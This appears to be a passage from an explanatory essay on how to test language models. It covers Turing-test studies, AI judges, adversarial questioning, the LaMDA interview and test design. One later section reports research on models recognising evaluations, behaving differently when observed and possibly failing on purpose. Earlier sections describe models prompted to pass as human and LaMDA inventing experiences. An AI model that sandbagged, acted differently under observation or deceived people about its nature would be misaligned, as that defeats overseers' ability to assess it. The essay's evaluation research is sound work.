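The researchers described the experiment to a model and used the prompt it suggested for the imitator. The prompt called for short, slightly careless messages without lists or balanced arguments. So the model identified, without being told, roughly what would make a machine seem human, which Bergen had doubted that GPT-4.5 and Llama could do. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human witness's answer, which removed one clue that might have exposed the machine.

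They also sorted all 178 judgements from the games by what the judge had relied on. The score in the last column is the number of right judgements minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total, so 0 means the two were equally common.

| What the judge relied on | Judgements | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Memories, tastes, feelings and other signs of a personal life | 73 | 0.14 |
| Language style | 58 | −0.35 |
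| What AI systems supposedly can or can't do | 24 | 0.29 |
| Experience of the physical world | 14 | 0.00 |
| Coherence with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Judges who relied on language style did worse than chance. Sixteen of them mentioned colloquial Finnish, in 23 judgements, always as a sign of a person. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times.

In one game, the judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their 10-year-old selves. One said, in slang, not to worry so much about what other people think. The other recommended exercise and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge picked the first as the human because of a missing comma and a colloquial verb, and didn't mention the advice.

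Relying on what AI can do appeared to work, but this result is less certain. Segersven and Henttonen call it significant in one place, but in their analysis it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The two researchers also disagreed at first about how to classify 69 of the 178 judgements, so small differences between the groups don't mean much.

Judges rarely checked for coherence, and doing so didn't help. Of the nine judgements based on such checks, four were right and five wrong, which is far too few to show that the checks never work. But the imitator's prompt allowed it to forget details, change its view slightly and occasionally be inconsistent, so a judge might have mistaken a slip like supper at the Blue Kettle for ordinary human forgetfulness.

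### Why GPT-4-Turbo failed

A test in New Zealand had the opposite result. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues ran 37 games without a time limit, and all but one interrogator identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine. The researchers concluded in *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (2025) that claims that language models pass Turing's test were unsupported.

They blamed the five-minute limit in earlier tests for part of the disagreement. Their own games averaged about 14 minutes, and only 4 of the 74, a total that includes games without a machine, ended within five. But time is a weak explanation, because the length of a game didn't predict whether the interrogator was right. GPT-5 and Llama also passed the 15-minute version in California, and ChatGPT 5.2 passed in games that took at least half an hour.

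The model and its instructions probably explain much more. GPT-4-Turbo was older than the models that passed. It was instructed to use formal language, in at most two sentences, with frequent grammatical errors, which is an odd way for a student to chat. It was also instructed to wait before replying, but a language model can't do that on its own, so unless the software added a delay, quick replies may have revealed that it was a machine.

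Rathi, Bergen and Jones show in *Judging the Judges* how much such instructions matter. They had students talk to GPT-4o under various prompts, and then 50 other students read the conversations. The readers judged GPT-4o human 84% of the time when the prompt asked for informal writing with spelling mistakes, 64% when it asked for a moody, sarcastic character, and 30% when it gave minimal instructions.

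Temtsin and colleagues also ran Turing's original game, which most researchers leave out. In it, a man pretends to be a woman, and interrogators identified the man in 43% of games. They read Turing as saying that a machine passes if interrogators identify it no more often than they identify the man. GPT-4-Turbo clearly failed, since interrogators identified it in 97% of games. GPT-4.5 with its persona would have passed, since Jones and Bergen's interrogators identified it in 27% of games, but the comparison is rough because the participants and procedures were different.

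### People mistaken for machines

At the first Loebner Prize contest, in 1991, three judges decided that Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare, was a computer. They apparently thought she knew more about the plays than a person would. Researchers call this kind of mistake the confederate effect, because contest organisers called the hidden human witnesses confederates.

People still often mistake other people for machines. In the live two-party games that Rathi and colleagues studied, interrogators recognised a human witness only 71% of the time. One judge was completely sure that a human witness was an AI, partly because of the food the witness mentioned, and wrote, "Who brings chips and guac to friendsgiving". Another verdict, also given with complete confidence, was that GPT-4o was human because it typed "hbu" and "prob".

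These interrogators identified machines correctly 60% of the time and called them human the other 40%. They called people human 71% of the time, so a verdict of "human" was only about 1.8 times as likely for a person as for a machine. If half the witnesses are people, that verdict raises the chance that a witness is a person from 50% to about 64%.

Judges sometimes mistake people for machines even when they can hear the conversation. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports that judges of spoken dialogues correctly classified 70% of conversations between two people.

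In a three-party test, the machine wins only when the interrogator picks it over a real person. GPT-4.5 couldn't have been more human than the people it beat, so its 73% win rate must partly reflect how interrogators expected people to behave. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. Testing this would be easy and would show how much of the machine's advantage came from the character it played.

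### Machines as judges

Language models can also take the interrogator's role. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games in California, asking them which conversation in each pair had the human witness.

| Judge | All pairs | Machine without a persona | Machine with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
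| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| People | 55% | 69% | 40% |

The language models did much better than people, but the personas misled them too. The best judge was GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on statistical patterns, such as how predictable each word is to a language model. It chose correctly 89% of the time, and the personas made little difference to it. However, it was right only 59% of the time when the machine was ELIZA, which both language models in the table identified every time. GPTZero probably had trouble with ELIZA because people had written all of ELIZA's words, even though its replies made little sense.

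GPTZero's success is another reason to separate the two tests, because it can detect a machine without following the conversation. A machine can also pass without understanding much of what the interrogator might have asked. The results may overstate the newer judges' ability, since the witnesses were older models and the judges may have seen a lot of their writing during training.

Other studies found that AI judges did far worse. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports an October 2026 study in which seven chatbots identified only three AI participants across 98 tests. In *Human or Machine?*, nine AI models averaged 45% accuracy in classifying spoken dialogues, compared with 73% for people. Several labelled most of the dialogues as conversations between two people. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes group chats with 17 people in which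 AI examiners also did worse than the human participants.

Part of the difference may come from the form of the question. A judge that tends to call everyone human will catch almost no machines when it considers witnesses one at a time. If it is told that exactly one of two witnesses is a machine, it has to choose one. Comparison also helped GPTZero, which correctly judged 77% of single conversations and 89% of pairs.

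Skill at imitation sometimes tracks general ability. Mitropolsky and colleagues had nine language models imitate and question one another, and the resulting ranking broadly agreed with standard capability tests. The models asked about science and logic more often than human interrogators do in Turing tests. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 had to decide whether it was talking to another copy of itself. The witness, Gemini 3.1 Pro, admitted that it was performing as Claude, and Claude concluded that it would expect such honest reflection from a Claude model.

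An interrogator may fail to tell a machine from a person because the two are alike, or because the interrogator misses the differences. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, found a way to separate these explanations. They showed 3,824 people a short story about a social situation, such as a lie or a misunderstanding, with two written answers to a question about it, one from a person and one from a GPT model. Each participant made a single choice. Both answers were correct, so nobody could spot the machine by its failure to understand the story.

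A simple statistical model could still separate GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5% accuracy, using 12 features including length, punctuation and typing errors. People did much worse, scoring 0.77 when asked to find the machine's answer and 0.27 when asked to find the person's, on a scale where 0 means guessing. They still judged partly by length, which had been a good clue to GPT-4's answers but no longer distinguished GPT-5's. Frequent chatbot users did better at finding the machine's answer, probably because they had learned newer clues.

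GPT-5 scored about 2 on both tasks when it took the judge's place, but its explanations of its choices were less accurate than people's explanations of theirs. For example, it described detailed answers as a sign of a machine, but its choices showed that it had treated them as a sign of a person. An interrogator who followed GPT-5's explanation would have misread that clue.

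## What a pass or a failure shows, and what adversarial questioning costs

A tester asks whether one kilogram of steel weighs more than two kilograms of feathers, and the system answers that they weigh the same. To conclude from this that the system doesn't understand weight, the tester has to assume five things, any of which could be false.

1. The answer was wrong.
2. The system would get the question wrong again.
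3. Anyone who understood weight would have got it right.
4. Nothing except a lack of understanding kept the system from the right answer.
5. A system that fails this question will fail at weight in general.

The answer about the feathers was wrong, but many questions have no single right answer. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) give the example of whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies that Ed ate a sandwich. Most Americans would probably say no, though some regulators have argued for yes. They also cite a finding that about 20% of the items in several tests of this kind were significantly ambiguous.

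Asking again in fresh conversations shows whether the error is stable. The remaining premises are harder to check.

### When a human baseline is needed

Testers often assume that anyone who understands a concept, such as weight, would answer their question correctly, without asking any people. They can be badly wrong, as with Studdiford and Lupyan's stew problem, which fewer than 1% of people answered as expected. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this mistake anthropofabulation, which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* defines as scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a related double standard, in which critics dismiss people's errors as slips but count a model's errors as proof that it lacks the ability.

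The obvious remedy is to give people the same test, with the same wording and conditions, as *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (Ivanova, 2023) recommends.

Test conditions can reverse a result. In one experiment, people did better than language models at matching a verb to its subject across several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) reports that when another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few worked examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than anyone had tried on people.

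A tester needs a human baseline to compare a machine with people or to argue that an error shows a lack of understanding. The baseline matters less when the only question is whether to rely on the system. A hospital that wants a chatbot to calculate doses has to know how often the chatbot is wrong, but people's error rate also matters if the chatbot would replace them.

### Competence and performance

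Even when people find a question easy, a system can fail it for reasons that have little to do with understanding, so that its performance falls short of its competence. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of babies, who drop their favourite toys as if they don't know the toys will fall. Psychologists suspected that babies have poor control of their hands, so they showed the babies puppet shows instead. The babies stared longer at objects that floated in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected unsupported objects to fall.

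Millière and Rathkopf define a machine's competence as its computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. They describe three things that can hide this competence in a language model.

- **The question may demand a second skill.** A researcher can ask a model whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English, or can check which sentence the model itself treats as more probable. The two methods give different results, and the models often do better on the second, which doesn't require them to make a judgement about grammar.
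- **The model may have too little computing time.** One experimental model had to fill a gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the "blank" were too big. After a few internal steps it preferred "jars", and after more steps it preferred "glow sticks", which is right.
- **Another process may interfere.** Small networks that had learnt a general method for a type of addition still made mistakes until further training removed the sums they had memorised earlier.

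A test's result also depends on which answers it permits. Some image-recognition programs that had to choose from a fixed list of labels made seemingly bizarre errors, such as identifying meaningless noise as a crossword puzzle or an armadillo. When Firestone and a colleague gave people the same restriction, people agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict. Similarly, a language model that may answer only "yes" or "no" can't object to a false premise.

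This defence could excuse any failure, so it is worth taking seriously only if it predicts that the failure will disappear once the obstacle is removed. Firestone's example is Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee whose teachers suspected that only the shape of the vocal tract stops apes from speaking. They raised Nim among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learnt some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, so the excuse failed, which strengthened the case that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn language.

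Researchers sometimes disagree about what counts as an obstacle. Martha Lewis and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell tested GPT models and people on letter analogies, such as "if 'abc' changes to 'abd', what should 'pqrs' change to?" (the answer is "pqrt"). When they shuffled the order of the alphabet, the models did much worse, while people did about as well as before. They concluded that the models' grasp of analogies was fragile. Other researchers replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which those models did badly without a programming tool.

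Millière and Rathkopf favour the second explanation, which a tester could check by numbering the letters for the model. If the errors then disappeared, the reply would be right about analogies, but someone who needed the model to work with unfamiliar sequences would still have had good reason not to trust it.

### New proofs and simple mistakes

In May 2026, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. That same month, the chat version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 clearly rejected only 34 of BullshitBench's 100 nonsense questions. In November, as Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which settled a central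 open problem in theoretical computer science.

These results show that a general verdict on language models can be badly wrong. The disproof of the conjecture would almost immediately have refuted anyone who had argued from the nonsense questions that language models can't reason. A different model took the nonsense test, though, so the results don't show how uneven a single system is. A proof is correct if every step is correct, whatever else the model that wrote it gets wrong, but it doesn't show that the model would notice a mistake in a question about Marie Curie.

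A general verdict on a person is often reasonable because human abilities tend to come together. Someone who can prove a new theorem can almost certainly add up a bill. This has long been less true of machines. Firestone noted in 2020 that programs which solved university mathematics problems could fail to add up seven ones. Today this may be partly because developers train reasoning models heavily on problems whose answers a program can check. Many mathematics problems are of this kind, but a program can rarely check how well a model handled a conversation with a confused customer.

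Uneven ability also makes average scores hard to interpret. Suppose half of a test is arithmetic and half is false-premise questions. One system passes 70% of each half, and another passes all the arithmetic and 40% of the false-premise questions. Both score 70%, but a user who is often mistaken about the facts should strongly prefer the first system.

A failure is therefore good evidence about how a system will answer very similar questions, and increasingly weak evidence about less similar ones. It also undermines Dennett's quick-probe assumption, because a few questions can stand in for the rest only if a system that has some abilities tends to have the others.

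### From a right answer to understanding

The argument that a pass shows understanding needs similar premises, and the weakest is usually that only a system that understood could have answered correctly. Mitchell's 2025 lecture *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes a test of this premise. Her group gave people and three AI models, including OpenAI's o3, puzzles that required them to work out how one coloured grid turned into another and apply the same change to a new grid. The group also asked them to state the rule behind the change.

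When people produced the correct grid, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, o3's rule ignored direction and did not fit the examples, but happened to produce the right grid. Mitchell argues that accuracy alone can overestimate a model's ability to reason abstractly.

Some of the remaining 30% of rules fitted every example but differed from the one the puzzle's author intended, for instance because they used the numbers that stood for colours in the models' version. Such a rule is a poor sign if the tester wants to know whether the model sees shapes as people do, but it still correctly solves the puzzle as the model received it.

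Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing a successful method just because people don't use it. They argue that a machine that looks up sums in a huge table isn't competent at addition, because it fails on any sum that isn't in the table, but a network that has learnt a general method is competent, even if people don't add that way. This seems right, and it means a tester does better to ask how far a machine's method carries over to new cases than whether the machine thinks as we do.

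A single kind of question can't show whether a system has an ability. Ivanova points out that a system that passes twenty varied tests of logic is more likely to have the ability than one that passes a single test, because one shortcut would rarely work on all twenty.

### Friendly questions and the LaMDA interview

In adversarial questioning, the tester looks for questions that a shallow system is likely to fail, while in cooperative questioning, the tester helps the system do well, for example by giving it hints or worked examples. Cooperation is useful for finding out what a system can do at its best. But the tester can end up suggesting the answer, as happened in 2022 when Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, and a collaborator interviewed the company's language model LaMDA.

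Near the start of the interview in *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), Lemoine told LaMDA that he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. LaMDA agreed and said it was a person. The question assumes that LaMDA is sentient and asks only whether it wants others to know, so a model that tends to go along with users would be likely to agree. Lemoine later told LaMDA that the conversation was meant to convince more engineers that it was a person. He didn't try the obvious control, which was to ask LaMDA in a fresh conversation whether it would like people to know that it was *not* sentient.

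Lemoine also let some very odd answers pass. When LaMDA said that spending time with friends and family gave it joy, he moved on to what made it sad without asking who the family were. LaMDA said it sometimes went days without talking to anyone and became lonely, but shortly afterwards it said that people feel lonely after days of separation and that it had no such separation. Lemoine reasonably asked why it used the same word, but he didn't mention the contradiction.

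Some of Lemoine's questions were better. When LaMDA compared enlightenment to a broken mirror that nobody can repair, he asked what it is that breaks. LaMDA answered "the self", which suits the comparison. He also told LaMDA he had noticed it claiming to have done things it couldn't have done, such as being in a classroom. LaMDA replied that it was trying to show empathy, because it had felt the same "in a similar situation". That reply repeats the false claim. Lemoine then asked how he could tell that LaMDA really had the feelings it described, but he didn't ask what the similar situation had been.

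The published LaMDA interview combines nine conversations. Lemoine and his collaborator shortened it, reordered some exchanges and rewrote some of their own questions, but didn't alter LaMDA's words. They disclosed all this and gave their colleagues at Google a link to the full transcripts. Someone who reads only the interview can't tell how often LaMDA answered differently, and Lemoine noted that its personality could vary from one conversation to the next.

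Curtis and Savulescu report in *Is Google's LaMDA conscious?* that Google strongly denied that LaMDA was sentient and put Lemoine on leave. Harder questions wouldn't have settled whether LaMDA had feelings, because a system without feelings could learn to answer them too. But they would have shown how easily LaMDA produced a made-up life story.

### The case for adversarial questioning

In 1904, a German horse called Clever Hans was famous for doing arithmetic, reading clocks and naming composers by tapping a hoof. People suspected a trick, but he could do it when his trainer was away, and an official inquiry concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, and when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. As Mitchell recounts, the horse had been using tiny changes in the questioner's expression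 to know when to stop tapping. Pfungst couldn't suppress these changes in his own expression even when he tried.

The people who tested Hans before Pfungst could have asked him sums for years without learning whether he could count, although each correct answer would have seemed to confirm it. A horse that could count and a horse that could read faces would both have answered correctly, so only a question for which the two explanations predicted different answers could separate them. Similarly, if a competent language model and a shallow one would both pass a test, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and even a thousand such passes provide almost no evidence of which one you are testing.

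A pass is also stronger evidence when the tester has tried hard to make the system fail. A company that wants to claim that its system understands contracts should therefore welcome hostile questions, because answering them well is the best evidence it can get. If the system fails, it is better for a tester to find out than for a customer to do so after signing a contract.

Adversarial questioning needn't be unkind or biased towards failure. Mitchell describes a 2007 experiment in which babies reached for a puppet that had helped another up a hill, apparently because they liked helpfulness. In 2012, sceptics noticed that the climbing puppet had bounced after being helped, and found that babies chose whichever puppet was associated with the bouncing. The original researcher responded with new experiments, and in 2024 a study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.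 Each side looked for other explanations of the other's results. Mitchell thinks AI researchers do too little of this, and says reviewers in the field often dismiss repeated experiments as lacking novelty.

The method's critics accept much of this. Bowman and Dahl acknowledge that systems with excellent test scores can fail dramatically on simple questions about the same skills the test covers. They object to what researchers do with the failures.

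### Questions chosen because a model fails them

Suppose two systems, A and B, each get 90 of 100 questions right and miss none of the same ones. A tester publishes the ten questions A got wrong as a hard new test. A scores zero on it and B scores 100%, although they are equally good. Any system that makes mistakes would score zero on a test made up only of the questions it got wrong.

Bowman and Dahl warn that tests made of questions written to fool a particular model reward other systems for being different from that model rather than better. Such tests also leave out everything the original model did well, so a new system could lose those skills without anyone noticing. Bowman and Dahl were responding partly to Dynabench, a platform on which people wrote questions of this kind. Its organisers had good reasons for the approach, since models were quickly reaching top scores on ordinary tests,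 often through shortcuts.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured the distortion with 18 language models. They removed the easy questions from existing tests instead of asking people to write hard ones.

1. They partly trained one of the models, the "adversary", on the task.
2. Using the adversary's internal representation of each question, they trained many simple classifiers on random portions of the data.
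3. They discarded the questions that most of the classifiers got right.
4. They repeated the last two steps until few questions were left to discard, and gave what remained to all 18 models.

In one test, models had to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Most scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After the strongest adversary had filtered the set, none scored above 45% on the remaining examples, where guessing would give about 33%. The models' ranking also changed with the adversary. A model usually fell several places when it served as its own adversary, and none rose.

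Human annotators also disagreed most on the surviving questions. Some were probably difficult, but others may have been ambiguous or had the wrong answer in the key. A tester who keeps only the questions that a good system fails will also collect their own errors.

Phang and colleagues found signs of the same bias in questions that people wrote to fool a model. In two rounds of one such collection, most models did no better than chance, and the model the writers were trying to fool did markedly worse than chance. All of these models were small by present standards, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would do, but the bias comes from the selection of questions and doesn't depend on model size.

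Adversarial questions are still useful, as Phang and colleagues themselves stress. A system's failures on them can show what is wrong with it but can't be used to rank it against other systems. Bowman and Dahl suggest a fairer comparison, in which testers try to fool several systems and measure how hard each one is to fool.

### Published failures and famous questions

Individual users select questions in the same way when they share only the funniest failure. If a system answers 98% of simple questions correctly, someone who tries 50 of them has a

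1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup> ≈ 64%

chance of finding at least one mistake. A screenshot of that mistake looks the same whether it took one attempt or fifty. Someone who reports a failure should therefore say how many questions came before it. In research the pressure can run the other way, and Mitchell complains that conferences resist negative results because AI is improving so fast.

Publishing a question also tends to ruin it as a test, because online discussion of the question and its answer can enter the training data of later models. Ivanova advises against using well-known questions or slightly altered versions of them, because a model may connect a "prize" that doesn't fit in a suitcase with the trophy in the original. An altered question can also mislead in the opposite direction, when the model gets it wrong by drawing on the original, as GPT-4 did when it brought May and June into a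 puzzle that no longer contained them.

For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can check whether a question was in the training data, so a later model's success on a famous probe might reflect a real improvement or just training on that question. Testers can guard against this by keeping their questions secret, but that makes it hard for anyone else to check the result. François Chollet, who designed the grid puzzles on which Mitchell's were based, compromised by publishing 800 of his 1,000 puzzles and keeping the other 200 secret.

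### Unusual questions and ordinary use

A system's failure rate on trick questions does not estimate how often it will fail its users, because few people ask a chatbot questions like "How do you sporgle a morgle?" If a system fails 30% of trick questions and 1% of ordinary ones, and one message in a thousand resembles a trick question, its overall failure rate is about 1.03%. The trick questions therefore hardly affect most users. They can still matter if the rare failures are serious, for example when a patient's question rests on a false belief about a drug.

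Unusual questions can also show a model that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and programming sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model several questions about every record, such as whether a slightly wrong answer would harm anybody, and counted how many of its replies pointed to a test.

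They summarised the results as the probability that a randomly chosen test receives a higher count than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three large companies did better than its predecessors. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues found in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that, among models whose weights are public, awareness of being tested grows with size.

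Li and colleagues asked, among other things, whether the person asking seems to know already what a good answer would look like, as testers who ask about steel and feathers plainly do. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an earlier experiment in which a control question alone made some models suspect a test. These models also guessed "test" too often, so a model may treat a sincere but strange question as a trick.

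Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their result is probably an upper limit on how often the models would notice a test unprompted. Models that notice a test also may not change their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models behaved noticeably differently when they had reason to think someone was observing them, and another in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. Still, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

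Recognising a test probably matters least for questions of ability. Suspecting a test doesn't give a model the ability to solve a birthday puzzle, although the model could take more care or, in principle, fail on purpose. Recognising a test matters more for questions about habits, such as whether the model corrects a user's mistake. A model that suspects a test needs only weak clues to object, much like GPT-3 after Cammarata's prompt warned it to expect nonsense. Rejecting an absurd question about "fiduciary intensity" is therefore limited evidence that the model would correct a user who sincerely believes that Marie Curie won three Nobel Prizes.

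## Putting the questions together into a test

Testers can avoid many of these problems by making the important decisions before they ask the first question. A sound test has six steps.

1. State the ability that the system should have and which answers would count against it. "Understands meetings" is too vague for any answer to refute.
2. Write original questions. Each needs a near variant, in which a small change reverses the right answer. Any line that puts pressure on the system also needs a matched control.
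3. Fix the follow-up questions and the scoring rules, including the rule for evasive replies.
4. Ask each question several times in fresh conversations, and record the model's exact version and settings.
5. Give people the same questions under the same conditions. Decide beforehand how many of them must answer a question correctly for it to stay in the test.
6. Report every result, including the results for questions dropped in the fifth step.

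The scoring rules have to cover the whole conversation. Xuan, Song and colleagues point out in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) that many tests record an entire interaction but score only its final result. A system that needs three hints then gets the same mark as one that needs none.

### A worked example

A quorum is the smallest number of members who must be present for a meeting's decisions to count. Suppose a tester wants to check the claim that a system can tell whether a vote is valid when it knows the quorum. The claim would be weakened if the system based its answer on how many people voted yes and ignored how many came. To check for this, the tester writes two versions of a question.

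- A choir's committee has nine members and a quorum of five, and it decides by simple majority. Four members come on Tuesday, and all four vote to buy a piano. Is the decision valid? (No, because only four came.)
- The same committee meets, but five members come. Three vote to buy a piano and two vote against. Is the decision valid? (Yes.)

Only the three-to-two vote counts, although the unanimous vote looks more convincing. A system that always says yes or always says no gets one version right. A system that goes by the size of the majority may get both wrong.

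The tester then writes down what to do after each kind of reply. For the first version, the script might look like this.

| Reply | What the tester asks next | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Good: "No, they were one short" | The follow-up question | Right unaided |
| Right without a reason: "No" | "Why not?" | Right unaided if the reason is attendance, otherwise failed |
| Wrong: "Yes, it was unanimous" | "What does a quorum of five mean?", then the original question again | Right with help if the system corrects itself, otherwise failed |
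| Evasive: "It depends on the choir's rules" | "Assume there are no other rules. Is the decision valid?" | Score the new answer as above, and count a second evasion as a failure |

The first evasion costs nothing because it may be sensible, since some clubs let absent members vote by post.

The separate score for answers that needed help comes from exams for people. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) describes exams in which university students typed their answers to an AI interviewer. Students earned full credit for a point if they volunteered it or produced it after a general prompt such as "Can you say more?" They earned only partial credit if the interviewer had to ask about the point specifically.

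Each version also has a follow-up question.

- After the first: "A fifth member turns up when the others have gone home and says she is in favour. Is the decision valid now?" (No, because five members were never there together.)
- After the second: "Could one of the two opponents have stopped the purchase by staying at home?" (Yes, because only four members would have been there.)

The question about staying at home is probably the better one. The other side usually wins more easily when opponents stay away, so a system that relies on this pattern will say no. If the system gets either follow-up wrong, the tester asks how many members were present together and repeats the question.

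Here is a scoring sheet with invented results from ten conversations for each version and from 20 people.

| Question | Right unaided | Right with help | Failed | People right unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four present, all in favour | 9 | 1 | 0 | 19 of 20 |
| Fifth member turns up late | 6 | 1 | 3 | 12 of 20 |
| Five present, three in favour | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 of 20 |
| Opponent stays at home | 4 | 3 | 3 | 17 of 20 |

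Suppose the tester had decided to keep only questions that at least 80% of people answered correctly. The question about the late member falls below that threshold, perhaps because people assumed that a committee can approve a decision afterwards. The tester drops the question but still reports its scores.

The other results support the claim as the tester stated it. The system nearly always applied the quorum when it only had to compare two numbers. But it often missed that an absence can block a vote, which counts against any broader claim that it understands how a quorum works.

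Finally, the tester pushes back on a correct answer. The tester makes 20 copies of a conversation in which the system has just said, correctly, that four members were too few. In ten copies, the tester writes "Nobody was against it, so surely it counts" and asks for a final answer. In the other ten, the matched control, the tester only asks for a final answer. If the system changes its answer in three of the pushback copies and one of the control copies, the difference could easily be chance, because there are so few copies.

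### How many answers are enough

Suppose the system answers 30 different questions about quorums without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 30 clean answers in a row is

(1 − p)<sup>30</sup>.

The chance of 30 clean answers falls to 5% when the failure rate is about 9.5%, because 0.905<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.05. At 95% confidence, the tester can rule out failure rates above about 9.5%, but a system that fails one question in eleven could still have produced this perfect score. Dividing 3 by the number of clean answers gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

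| Clean answers, with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The calculation assumes independent answers, but repeating questions often breaks this assumption. If a system always answers the same question the same way, ten questions asked three times each give only ten independent answers, and the limit is 26%. To learn about the ability in general, the tester needs more stories, such as ones about shareholders' meetings and school boards.

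Small samples are just as imprecise when there are some failures. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) found that an automatic check on a company's ordering chatbot had caught two of nine recurring problems. The check's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 55%. Comparing two systems takes even more questions. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 80%, a tester needs to ask each system roughly 200 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

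### People, scripts and automated interviewers

A person who questions freely can follow up on any odd remark. No script would have included Ashley's question about what an "overflow" was, because nobody could have predicted Eugene Goostman's joke about its guinea pig. But another questioner would have had a different conversation, and questioning by people takes a lot of their time. Challen and Zilles cite an oral exam that took 20 hours for 40 students.

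A script is easy to repeat but can break down when the system gives an unexpected reply. In one fixed two-question test, the system must write four headlines and then change the second one. One model answered the first question with irrelevant computer code, so the second question made no sense. Branches like those in the quorum script reduce this problem, but only for replies the tester has foreseen.

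| Method | Depth | Repeatability | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free questioning by a person | High | Low | The questioner's time |
| Script with branches | Limited to replies foreseen in advance | High | Writing the script |
| Automated interviewer | Fairly high if its questions are sound | Moderate | Checking its questions and marks |

Automated interviewers are language models that question other models. In an early version, *KIEval* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), one model held a conversation of up to five rounds that started from a published exam question, and a separate model marked the replies. The researchers also trained a small model on the exam's questions and answers. It scored higher on the exam than a similar model without this training (76.8% against 52.8%), but lower in conversation (51.2 out of 100 against 66.3).

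This suggests that follow-up questions can expose memorised answers. However, the conversation score also covered relevance, coherence and conciseness, which all fell, so the extra training may just have made the model worse at conversation. The automatic marks correlated well with people's (0.81), but that comparison used single replies, so it is weak evidence about marking whole conversations.

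In *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) tested models with an interviewer that altered published questions before asking them. Four versions of a model that had been trained on the test questions averaged 69% on the original mathematics problems and 12% on the altered ones. The interviewer also told models when they were wrong, without giving the right answer, and let them try again. Over five repeated interviews, the standard deviation of the mathematics scores rose from 3.6 percentage points after the first attempt to 7.0 after the fifth, partly because feedback only sometimes helped a model solve a hard problem. Scores on factual questions became more consistent.

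Kim and colleagues estimated that their interviewer, GPT-4o, was about 90% accurate, so a tester can't assume that every question or mark is sound. *LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by checking questions before they were asked. Ten models took turns questioning one another over 3,600 rounds. The questioner saw how its opponent had done so far, then wrote a new question with an answer and a way to verify it. Three other models all had to accept the question before the opponent saw it.

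They rejected between 8% and 30% of each model's questions. They rejected Claude Opus 4.6's questions at the highest rate, although that model answered 91.3% of other models' questions correctly. Some of the rejected questions came with a calculation that contradicted the supplied answer. For others, the model's check of its own work had turned up a flaw, but the model left the question unchanged.

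The questions that passed seem to have exposed lasting weaknesses. A model that had failed a question in some subject, such as logic, failed 31.4% of the same questioner's later questions in that subject, compared with 7.1% where it had not failed before. With questions from other models, the rates were 18.3% and 3.6%. Part of the gap may exist only because weak models fail more often in every subject. Chen and colleagues also had no experts check the questions, so some apparent failures may be errors in the answer key.

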